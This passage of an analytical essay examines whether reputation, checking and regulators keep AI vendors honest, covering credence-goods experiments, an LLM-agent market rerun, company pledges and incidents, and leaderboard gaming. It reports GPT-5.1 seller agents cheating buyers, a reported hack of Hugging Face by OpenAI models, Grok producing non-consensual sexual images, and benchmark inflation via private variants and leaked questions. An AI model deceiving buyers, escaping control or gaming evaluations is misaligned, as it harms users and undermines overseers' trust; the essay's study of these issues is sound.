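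Buyers also had little power to punish sellers. In the version with reputation but no competition, a buyer met a given seller only about once every four rounds, so a seller who lost that buyer's trust risked only a few later sales. Each buyer knew only their own history and could not warn the others. And a seller who gave everyone the cheap treatment would still satisfy the half of buyers whose problems were minor.

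Letting buyers choose among sellers didn't solve this. Buyers chose low prices, and the average price they paid fell from 7.08 to 5.35 points, below the 6 points it cost to treat a serious problem. Under the reputation condition, sellers who earn no margin on honest service have no reason to provide it. Consistent with this, undertreatment was high in these markets, although the rise from 53% to 73% could be due to chance.

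Reputation seems to do more when buyers have better information. Verifiability alone did not help, but undertreatment fell from 60% to 38% when reputation was added. That comparison rests on few groups and is not statistically significant by itself. However, in a regression using all versions of the experiment, the combination significantly reduced undertreatment.

Liability made by far the largest difference. Every treatment worked, and buyers averaged 2.12 points, although sellers still overcharged three times out of four and buyers paid somewhat higher prices. No law is enforced as perfectly as this rule was. The software prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved, but outside the laboratory, someone has to prove that the service failed.

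Some sellers acted honestly without pressure from rules or reputation. In the market with no protection, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Buyers in such a market benefit from these sellers' honesty but cannot identify them beforehand.

### Why reputation works better for experience goods

Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran had earlier run similar markets for experience goods, in which the buyer always finds out afterwards whether the seller cheated. Dulleck and colleagues point out that their own market becomes an experience-goods market if every problem is serious. Reputation had a large effect in the earlier markets, and Dulleck and colleagues suggest that one reason is that buyers were certain to detect any cheating, which makes a good reputation worth more to a seller.

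Huck, Lünser and Tyran also found that it made no difference whether buyers saw only their own dealings with a seller or the seller's whole record with everyone. Dulleck and colleagues cite this result to explain why they gave buyers only their own history. But the result may not carry over to credence goods. Buyers of an experience good know exactly how the seller behaved after one purchase, so other people's records add little. With a credence good, a buyer often learns nothing from one purchase, so other people's records could be much more useful. For example, if a seller gives four buyers the cheap treatment in a round and each has a 50% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is 94%. Dulleck and colleagues leave open whether public records would have strengthened reputation in their market.

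Some evidence from repair shops suggests that shared information helps. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) describes a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes for customers, but letting customers diagnose the fault themselves did not. A clinic that shares its findings with other clinics would be doing something similar, as long as at least some of them can observe the quality in question.

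### The same market with AI agents

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reran this market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in all eight roles. Buyers could always choose among the four sellers, and the repeated markets again lasted 16 rounds. The seller agents either received no particular goal or were told to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness towards the buyer, or maximise the buyer and seller's combined payoff.

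Those instructions mattered far more than reputation. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff undertreated practically every serious problem, whether or not buyers could recognise the seller. Among sellers with no stated goal, reputation lowered the rate of undertreatment from almost 100% to 87%. Sellers told to care about fairness or the total payoff undertreated only 2% to 6% of serious problems, with or without reputation. The students in the comparable markets undertreated 73% without reputation and 64% with it.

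The buyer agents chose sellers mostly by price, and in many markets a single seller served about three of the four buyers. When sellers were self-interested and buyers could recognise them, buyers kept coming back even though they earned about half what they would have made by not trading. Erlei and Meub conclude that repeated dealings did not meaningfully restrain dishonest sellers, because buyers did not punish them.

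The effects on total income are harder to interpret. Reputation appeared to raise it in markets where sellers had no stated goal and to lower it where they were self-interested. But if half of all problems are serious and sellers undertreat every serious one, a group of eight can earn at most 12 points a round in total. The self-interested groups without reputation averaged about 15, so more than half of the simulated problems in those markets must have been minor. If the mix differed between markets, that alone could have raised or lowered incomes. The undertreatment rates do not have this problem, but they come from a single model about a year old, and newer agents might be better at remembering who cheated them.

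If the seller's goal matters so much, telling buyers what it is might help. In his earlier experiments, Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its goal. The markets lasted only one round, so sellers could not build reputations. When human buyers could see the goal, sellers whose model aimed at the joint payoff won customers from self-interested ones, and efficiency rose sharply. The improvement disappeared when the goal was hidden. Buyers in the experiment could rely on the disclosed goal being the real one, whereas the clinic would have to trust what its vendor told it.

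### Trust or check

Buyers in these laboratory markets learned for free whether their problem was solved. In practice checking costs time, and Bashir and colleagues built this into the game-theoretic model that treats trust as reduced monitoring. A user and a developer meet repeatedly, for example over ten rounds. The developer always supplies either a safe product or an unsafe one. Users follow one of five strategies:

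- always adopt the product and never check it
- never adopt it
- check every round, and adopt only if the product was safe the last time
- begin by checking every round, but after several safe rounds in a row adopt without question and check only now and then, returning to constant checks if one of them reveals an unsafe product
- begin by checking every round, but after several unsafe rounds in a row stay away and look only now and then for signs of improvement

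The fourth strategy most resembles ordinary trust. In the simulations, users who followed it began to trust after three safe rounds and then checked a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, they spent less than half as much on checks as users who checked every round.

The developer earns something whenever a user adopts the product. Making it safe costs extra, and supplying an unsafe one brings a penalty. Suppose that adoption is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs 1, the penalty is 0.5 and the game lasts ten rounds. A safe developer earns 4 − 1 = 3 per round. An unsafe developer earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 per round from a user who never checks. From a user who checks every round it earns 3.5 once and then nothing, which averages 0.35 per round. If a share *m* of users check and the rest always adopt, the unsafe developer's average is

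3.5(1 − *m*) + 0.35*m* = 3.5 − 3.15*m*.

This is no more than 3 if *m* is at least 0.5/3.15, or about 16%. A minority of vigilant users is therefore enough to make safety more profitable, and the other 84% get a safe product without doing anything.

But each vigilant user would be better off joining the 84% who don't check. As long as developers build safe products, a user who checks gets the same product as everyone else, with the added burden of checking. One user who stops barely changes the share who check. If enough users stop for these reasons, that share falls below 16% and unsafe products become more profitable. Economists call this free-riding, and it can happen even if every user understands that somebody has to check.

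Users may start checking again once they get hurt. In the simulations by Bashir and colleagues, a safe product was worth 4 per round to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. With an unsafe developer, a user who always adopts suffers that harm in all ten rounds, while one who checks suffers it once and so avoids an average loss of 0.72 per round. Constant checking is therefore better than blind adoption only if a check lowers the user's payoff by less than 0.72 times the share of developers who are unsafe. If a check lowers the payoff by 0.1, that share has to exceed 14%. If it lowers the payoff by 0.5, the share has to exceed 69%, and above 0.72 checking is never worthwhile. When all developers are safe, nobody gains from checking, so user checks alone can't keep every developer safe for long.

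The mathematical analysis of very large populations finds three simple outcomes that can last:

- Users stay away and developers are unsafe. This can last whenever unsafe products do users net harm.
- Everyone adopts unsafe products. This can last if an unsafe product is still better than none and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everyone adopts safe products. This can last if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

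In the last of these, users no longer check at all, and only the penalty keeps developers acting safely. The worked example could not stay in this state, because its penalty of 0.5 is less than its safety cost of 1.

Checks still affect how a population's behavior changes and where it settles. In one set of simulations, the penalty was only 0.1 and safety cost 0.5. When checks cost little, developers quickly became safe. When a check cost 0.5, developers alternated between safe and unsafe as users relaxed and grew wary again. When a check cost 1, users at first adopted without checking, developers took advantage, and adoption collapsed.

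Simulated users who learned by trial and error kept checking longer, because some of them always continued to experiment with it. When users experimented often, 56% of developers were still safe with a check costing 2, half the value of a safe product. A few people who keep checking, from curiosity or stubbornness, may thus protect the rest. Chris Rudge did something similar for other readers of Deloitte's report when he noticed that a book in it was invented.

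Users in this model keep what they learn to themselves. If those who checked warned the others, as in the market Klein and Leffler describe, far fewer than 16% would need to check. But users would be at least as tempted to leave the checking to someone else.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, an unsafe developer incurs the penalty in every round that someone adopts its product, even if no user ever checks. Some authority must therefore be watching, but the model includes no mechanism for this. A penalty of 0.5 could represent a 5% chance of a fine of 10, for example. Users in the good outcome are then relying on that authority to watch developers instead of checking for themselves.

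Developers in the model also can't change their behaviour halfway through, so it leaves out companies that build up trust and then cut quality. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a related model that includes partners who cooperate until the other side should have begun to trust them, then cheat. Even with these partners, reducing checks after a run of good behaviour promoted cooperation, most strongly where the temptation to cheat was large. Reducing checks also helped when partners made honest mistakes, because someone who isn't checking doesn't retaliate over an accident.

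The reputation condition gives a rough idea of how much checking would deter a company from exploiting trust. With the payoffs in the worked example, and next round's income valued at 0.9 of this round's, honesty is more profitable if a company that cheats has at least about a 2% chance per round of being found out and dropped. A user who opened one recording in fifty would be checking often enough, provided each check revealed the truth.

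Bashir and colleagues assume that users always see what goes wrong, and they acknowledge leaving out cases in which users see only some of it. The assumption is reasonable for a drug name in a consultation note. But the clinic cannot check whether recordings have been deleted, so it would make no difference there if the 2% were 100%.

### Watching the regulator instead

Users who can't check a product themselves might check whether someone else does. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models this with users, developers, and regulators who can either enforce safety rules or avoid the expense. The regulators could be government bodies or private firms, such as auditors, that a government has given the job to.

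In the basic version, users can't tell diligent regulators from lazy ones. Enforcement costs money and brings the regulator nothing, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying. Heavier penalties for developers don't help, because nobody imposes them. Paying regulators a bonus for each unsafe developer they catch works better, but it can lead to cycles. Once regulators enforce the rules, developers comply, so regulators can no longer earn bonuses. They then enforce less, and unsafe products return.

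The result changes if regulators have public reputations and users adopt AI only when the regulator's reputation is good. Regulators in the model receive funding only when people use AI, so a regulator that neglects enforcement loses money. In the simulations, full adoption was worth 4 to the regulator. When enforcement cost 0.5, the funding covered it once more than one user in eight was willing to adopt on these terms, and safe products and widespread trust followed. When enforcement cost 5, more than even full adoption would bring in, neither safety nor trust developed in most cases. Insisting on a good regulator could then leave users worse off, because they turned down unsafe products that would still have been useful to them.

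Following regulators' records takes users much less work than checking products. A clinic would have to follow one or two regulators instead of testing every tool it buys, and it could learn whether a regulator has ever fined anyone without understanding how a model works. But Alalawi and colleagues assume users already have an accurate record. A regulator that has never fined anyone may be supervising honest developers or may not be checking, and the clinic would find it hard to tell which.

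## Whether AI companies pay for broken promises and incidents

Reputation restrains a seller only if buyers find out about misconduct and enough of them then leave. The vendor in the note-taking example would stay honest only if the yearly chance of exposure, multiplied by the share of customers who would then leave, was at least 5.6%. Even if it expected exposure every year, it would profit from cheating if fewer than 5.6% of its customers left each time. Since 2023, AI companies have weakened enough public promises and caused enough public harm to give some idea of how customers react.

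### How much outsiders find out

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Apple, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each company had met each one by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

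A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no evidence. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to publish how. A high score doesn't prove good conduct either. The scorers used only what companies had published about themselves, not leaks or press reports. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something else that contradicted it, so a company that published a good policy and then ignored it would have kept its score.

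Two scorers working separately agreed on only 76% of the scores, partly because a commitment such as "advancing privacy" could mean almost anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' plans for handling catastrophic risks and found the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them. Outsiders can more easily tell when a company hasn't published a plan at all. Of the 20 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

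*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers on how much they disclose, using 100 items such as whether they describe their training data and how people use their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect this is because big developers want to avoid a bad ranking but see little to gain from a very good one.

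The fall since 2024 partly reflects a harder test. The 2025 edition covered new companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter criteria for several items. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy its training took, but in 2025 it did not.

The research group EleutherAI objected that the first edition of the index measured how well a company documents a product, and that a large company could raise its score by hiring people to write more documents. Releasing the weights and training data, which would let outsiders check much more for themselves, was worth only 3 points out of 100. The critics had ties to a model that they thought the index had marked unfairly, so they were not neutral. They accepted that good documentation is useful to customers, so a clinic might care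 less about this objection than a researcher would.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades safety practices more broadly. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gave seven outside experts evidence on 37 indicators covering nine companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in winter 2025, four got a lower grade, three got the same grade and Meta rose from a D to a D+.

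The reviewers had to assume that companies' official reports were true. The indicators also include whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it backed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a grade partly reflects a company's views on policy. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

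The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approached certain danger limits. Customers could learn of this without an audit, from news coverage such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that companies can revise such commitments unilaterally, and that once one weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

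Companies volunteer less about incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 cases of AI-related harm from public databases and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told US investors before and after the incidents. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Journalists, victims and researchers presumably brought most of the others to light, and the databases don't include harms that nobody noticed.

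### ChatGPT and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not loosen its limits on military use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI announced the same day that it would replace Anthropic, in a deal worth up to $200 million according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Some ChatGPT users reacted at once. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, reported that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. From Saturday to Tuesday, daily deletions averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose 775% on Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the US that day and the most downloaded app on all phones by Monday.

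These increases don't show how many people left. If one US user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, OpenAI would lose an extra 0.8% of its US app users by having that rate triple for four days. Some of those users may have reinstalled the app later or kept using the website. ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide after the backlash, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*.

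It is also unclear how long the reaction lasted. Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, when deletions were still rising, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from more than 800 million in October 2025, though it might have grown faster without the boycott.

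Even a loss of market share would be hard to attribute to the Pentagon deal, because ChatGPT's share was already falling. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, or about two percentage points a month, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. The dispute also publicized Claude to people who may never have heard of it, and some of them probably downloaded it out of curiosity.

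Customers could punish OpenAI unusually easily because it announced the deal itself and a free rival took only a minute to download. If the resulting loss was still small and perhaps brief, a company will probably lose less from a fault that customers can't see.

The episode also went against the theory's assumption that all buyers want the same thing from a seller. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic for keeping its limits, while many consumers rewarded the company for doing so. Some consumers may have misunderstood what they were rewarding, since Anthropic had been supplying the Pentagon until that Friday and objected only to certain uses. The Future of Life Institute describes a later controversy over a reported link between Claude and a military strike that killed children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained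 that the use did not violate the company's limits.

### The Grok image scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) puts the number at around 3 million in 12 days, including 23,000 that probably showed minors.

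Grok gained users during the scandal. AIgazine, citing the data firm Similarweb, reported that monthly users rose from about 47 million in December to 60 million in January, and that downloads rose from about 11 million to 16 million. Some of this increase would probably have happened anyway, because January was Grok's fourth straight month of growth. But according to Kantrowitz (2026), downloads surged just as news broke that Grok would undress people on request, so the publicity may well have attracted users.

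Downloads later fell from more than 20 million in January to around 8.3 million in April, according to figures from another data firm, AppMagic, reported by Social Media Today. By then X had restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users, so people who wanted free pictures had less reason to download the app. The fall therefore doesn't show that customers had lost trust in xAI.

X had 125 million daily mobile users on 7 January, fewer than its rival Threads, but 9to5Mac attributed this mostly to a longer trend. Government buyers' reactions are harder to trace. In July, the Future of Life Institute still counted xAI among the companies actively seeking defence partnerships, but that doesn't show whether it won any.

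### Share prices and sales

Investors might punish a company even if its users don't. Economists measure this with an event study, which compares a company's share price in the days around some news with the price they would have expected from the rest of the market's movements. Researchers who studied 120 AI failures at listed companies this way found that share prices fell, especially at small firms. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average loss of 21%, but it covers only five firms, so one or two large losses could account for most of that average.

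These results on AI failures might not survive a correction for biases in the usual method. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) studied data breaches and other cyber incidents at listed companies from 2012 to 2022 and found effects on share prices about as large as earlier researchers had. After a later version of the analysis corrected for these biases, the overall effect was no longer statistically significant.

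A share price can also fall for reasons other than misconduct. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of language model failures, notes that a factual error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot contributed to a $100 billion fall in its parent company's market value. Investors may have concluded that Google was behind its competitors. OpenAI was still a private company at the end of 2025, so it had no public share price.

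Buyers in other industries have sometimes abandoned a product in large numbers after learning of its risks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of the diabetes drug Avandia. In 2007, an analysis of many trials linked it to heart problems, and the US drug regulator added a prominent warning. Avandia's share of prescriptions for its class of drugs under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, then fell from 56% to 19% in the Northeast and from 49% to 23% in the Midwest.

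Until then, heart safety had been a credence quality, since a doctor whose patient had a heart attack could not tell whether the drug had caused it. It took pooled trial data from many patients to show the risk, and doctors could then prescribe a close substitute. Buyers of AI seldom have comparable data.

### Why the penalty is often small

Joining the ChatGPT boycott took users very little effort. A clinic that drops its note-taking tool may have to get out of a contract, connect a new tool to its patient records and retrain its doctors. Economists call these switching costs. If switching would cost the clinic $8,000 and it would use the new tool for four years, it would put up with service worth up to $2,000 a year less than a rival's. Buyers like this may leave much more slowly than app users did, even when they have been treated worse.

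Customers also need a better company to switch to. Anyone who objected to Anthropic's weaker pause pledge would have found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs too. IBM discloses far more than these companies, but a buyer who needs the most capable model probably won't find it there. Gemini's gains suggest that consumers have real alternatives when they care about features or price, but those who cared about the pause pledge had hardly any among the leading developers.

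Buyers sometimes blame an entire industry for one company's misconduct. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal broke in 2015, other German carmakers lost an estimated 23.5% of their annual US sales, even after counting buyers who switched from Volkswagen, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies also share a reputation, so those that take fewer precautions benefit from their competitors' higher standards.

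In other cases the blame falls on the deployer, whose customers may not know which developer trained the model. In *RealHarm*, almost 90% of the incidents damaged the deployer's reputation. About a fifth of those had severe consequences, and the deployer often took the system offline. The collection includes only publicly reported failures, so it exaggerates how often a failure leads to bad publicity. A deployer could put pressure on the developer by threatening to change to another one, but it would face switching costs of its own.

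It is often hard even to learn whether anyone accepted responsibility. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents in a public database, and only 48 had a tag showing that a developer, deployer or someone else had responded. Some companies may have responded without anyone recording it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about whether developers or the buyers of their systems should be held responsible for failures.

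Reputation among customers gives the least protection to people who aren't customers. Users who asked Grok for undressed pictures of women got what they wanted, and the women couldn't respond by taking their business elsewhere because they weren't the customers. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a less obvious case from November 2024, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The changes threatened the outlets' income, but people using the search engine may not have noticed anything wrong.

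Companies' reports to investors show a similar gap. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted incidents and reported risks into 24 types, using AI models whose labels closely matched a human's on a sample. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. US law requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and harm to outsiders counts only if it is likely to hurt the company too.

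### When companies change course

Companies may still guard their reputations more carefully than these episodes suggest. The episodes show only the cases where fear of scandal failed to deter a company, and nobody can count the shortcuts that companies decided not to take. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also argues that the everyday reliability of consumer AI products is fairly easy to see, because reviewers document problems and publish error rates. The threat of losing customers may be enough to make companies maintain such visible qualities, even if no customers leave.

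Published scores have had some effect. After the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, every returning company disclosed something new, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two earlier examples in which public measurement seems to have changed conduct as well as disclosure. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI providers reduced gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public.

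X also rolled back Grok's image generation after governments around the world raised alarms, in what *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* calls a global outrage. Grok was gaining users that month, so a loss of customers is very unlikely to have been the reason. Governments can also act for people who can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't customers, provided the law gives governments grounds. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

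The effects of public and legal pressure can be difficult to separate. In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI's models had gone out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the foundation that controls OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to its board. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general already required the foundation to add a director from outside the for-profit company's board, and the deadline was about six weeks away. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* says the appointment looked like a public relations move, and the uproar over the hack may have influenced whom the foundation chose.

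## Leaderboards, benchmark scores and download counts as signals of quality

A clinic choosing a note-taking tool can look up how a developer's model ranks in a minute, even though it cannot see how the developer behaves internally. Rankings help buyers in much the same way that sharing findings helped the twenty clinics, because one organisation runs the tests and everyone can read the results. If a developer lets quality slip on something the tests measure, all its customers can find out at once, so it has more to lose. But when rankings influence customers, developers also have a reason to game them, and raising a score can be cheaper than improving a model.

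### How votes become a rating

The best-known voting leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which began at UC Berkeley in 2023 and is now called Arena. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that its scores had come to influence billions of dollars of investment.

A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A famous name therefore can't win votes by itself. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, the predicted chance that A wins is

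*E* = 1/(1 + 10ᵍ), where *g* = (*b* − *a*)/400.

Suppose A is at 1,200 and B at 1,300. Then *g* is 0.25 and A has a 36% chance of winning. Under the Elo system, which chess players use and which Arena used at first, A's rating after the vote becomes

*a* + *K*(*S* − *E*),

where *S* is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far a single vote can move a rating. With *K* = 10, an upset win would lift A by 6.4 points to 1,206.4 and lower B to 1,293.6. A loss, which the ratings already predicted, would cost A only 3.6 points.

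Arena later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula for *E* but finds the ratings that make all the votes, taken together, most likely. The order of the votes therefore no longer matters. If A and B were the only two models and A won 36% of their contests, A's rating would be 100 points below B's.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists assumptions behind Arena's rating method. One is that if model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. Another is that the contests are a fair sample. The paper found that Arena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. If voters start asking harder questions after Arena stops showing a model, that model's rating still reflects the easier ones.

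Even a fair vote measures only which answers visitors prefer. Someone who asks about a drug interaction may not know which answer is correct and may vote for the one that sounds more thorough. For such questions, neither the voter nor the buyer who reads the ranking can readily judge accuracy, even after using the model.

### Publishing only the best score

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under made-up names. In contests collected from January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. A developer could test many versions and publish only the score of the one it released.

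Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions of a model inflates its score even if all the versions are equally good, because some get lucky with the voters. When a model meets evenly matched rivals whose ratings are already reliable, the standard error of its rating after *n* votes is about 347/√*n* points. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, so two identical models could easily end up 15 points apart. On average, the highest rating among equally good versions is too high by 0.56 standard errors with two versions, 1.54 with ten, 2.00 with 27 and 2.25 with 50.

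| Variants tested | Overstatement with 1,000 votes each | Overstatement with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

An advantage of 22 points corresponds to winning 53% of contests instead of 50%, a difference few users would notice. It can still change a model's rank, because the leading models often have similar ratings. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

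Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the normal margin of error. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from such errors. Arena estimated the gain from 50 tests with 3,000 votes at about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table, and pointed out that it disappears as new votes come in. If a variant gained 22 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes would reduce the overstatement to about 7 points and 10,000 would reduce it to 2, but the launch publicity may be over by then.

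Both sides' numbers depend on how much the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. By the same arithmetic as in the table, these figures imply spreads of about 65 and 27 points. Arena objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. With a true spread of 20 points and 1,000 votes per variant, the winner of 27 variants would score about 46 points above a typical one. About 35 of those points would be a real advantage that would remain however many new votes came in. Arena regards helping developers find their best model as a good thing, and it is good for buyers who want what Arena's voters want.

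The two sides also disagree about fairness. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that had complained to Arena about how rarely its model appeared in contests, so they had a stake in the outcome. They argued that only favoured companies knew about private testing. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could take part if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025.

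Developers who enter models in Arena's contests also see what people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with published weights had received 29.7% between them. They then trained versions of a model on different mixtures of examples to test how useful the data were. Raising the share from Arena from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so a model might not gain as much on the leaderboard itself. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at one style of question without getting much better in general.

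Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants at perhaps three per developer. Arena did not agree to either. It promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised to label a score "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, though its score would be overstated by an average of 17 points if each variant had 1,000 votes.

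### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick, but the Maverick ranked second on Arena, with a rating of 1,417, was a different model. Meta's announcement mentioned that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", but this was easy to overlook. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first attributed the ranking to the released model, then added a correction.

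Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Arena changed its rules and said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please voters. A Meta executive denied the company had manipulated its scores. When Arena tested the unmodified version, it ranked below rivals that were already months old, according to Neowin.

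Other tests gave similar results for the released model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models on Epoch's composite index when it was released. A buyer who compared the two rankings would have noticed a discrepancy but not its cause.

The rating may have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental version, but the name attached to it misled buyers. A reseller further down the supply chain can mislead buyers in the same way by serving a cheaper model under the name of a highly ranked one.

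### Fixed tests and leaked questions

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions and marks the answers against a key, so the score doesn't depend on voters' tastes. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers, which is easy to understand but less precise than it looks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether models can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, has 66 tasks. If a model can do 60% of all tasks of this kind, its score on a random 66 of them could easily be anywhere from 48% to 72%. Repeating the same tasks smooths out variation between attempts but doesn't enlarge the sample of tasks.

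The answer key may also be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with expert mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Buyers who had compared models by a few points on the earlier version were relying partly on results from faulty questions.

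Leakage is harder to repair. If test questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model may remember the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of the problems unaided and has memorised a random share *m* of the answers. It will score

*p* + *m*(1 − *p*).

A model that could solve 60% of a benchmark's problems without having seen the answers, but has memorised a fifth of them, will score 68%. The extra eight points don't help a buyer, whose own problems were not on the test.

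Testers can reduce leakage by keeping the questions private, but if a model runs only on its developer's machines, they have to send the questions there, and the developer may see them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch ran one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on another company's machines for data security. It could do this because DeepSeek had published the weights. Buyers also have to trust whoever keeps the questions, and many people misunderstood who had the FrontierMath questions.

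### When a ranked company pays for the test

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, outsiders had the impression that AI companies could not see the problems. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* cites an Ars Technica article that said the questions remained unpublished so that companies couldn't train on them. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. Epoch had reported less than 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only after the o3 announcement.

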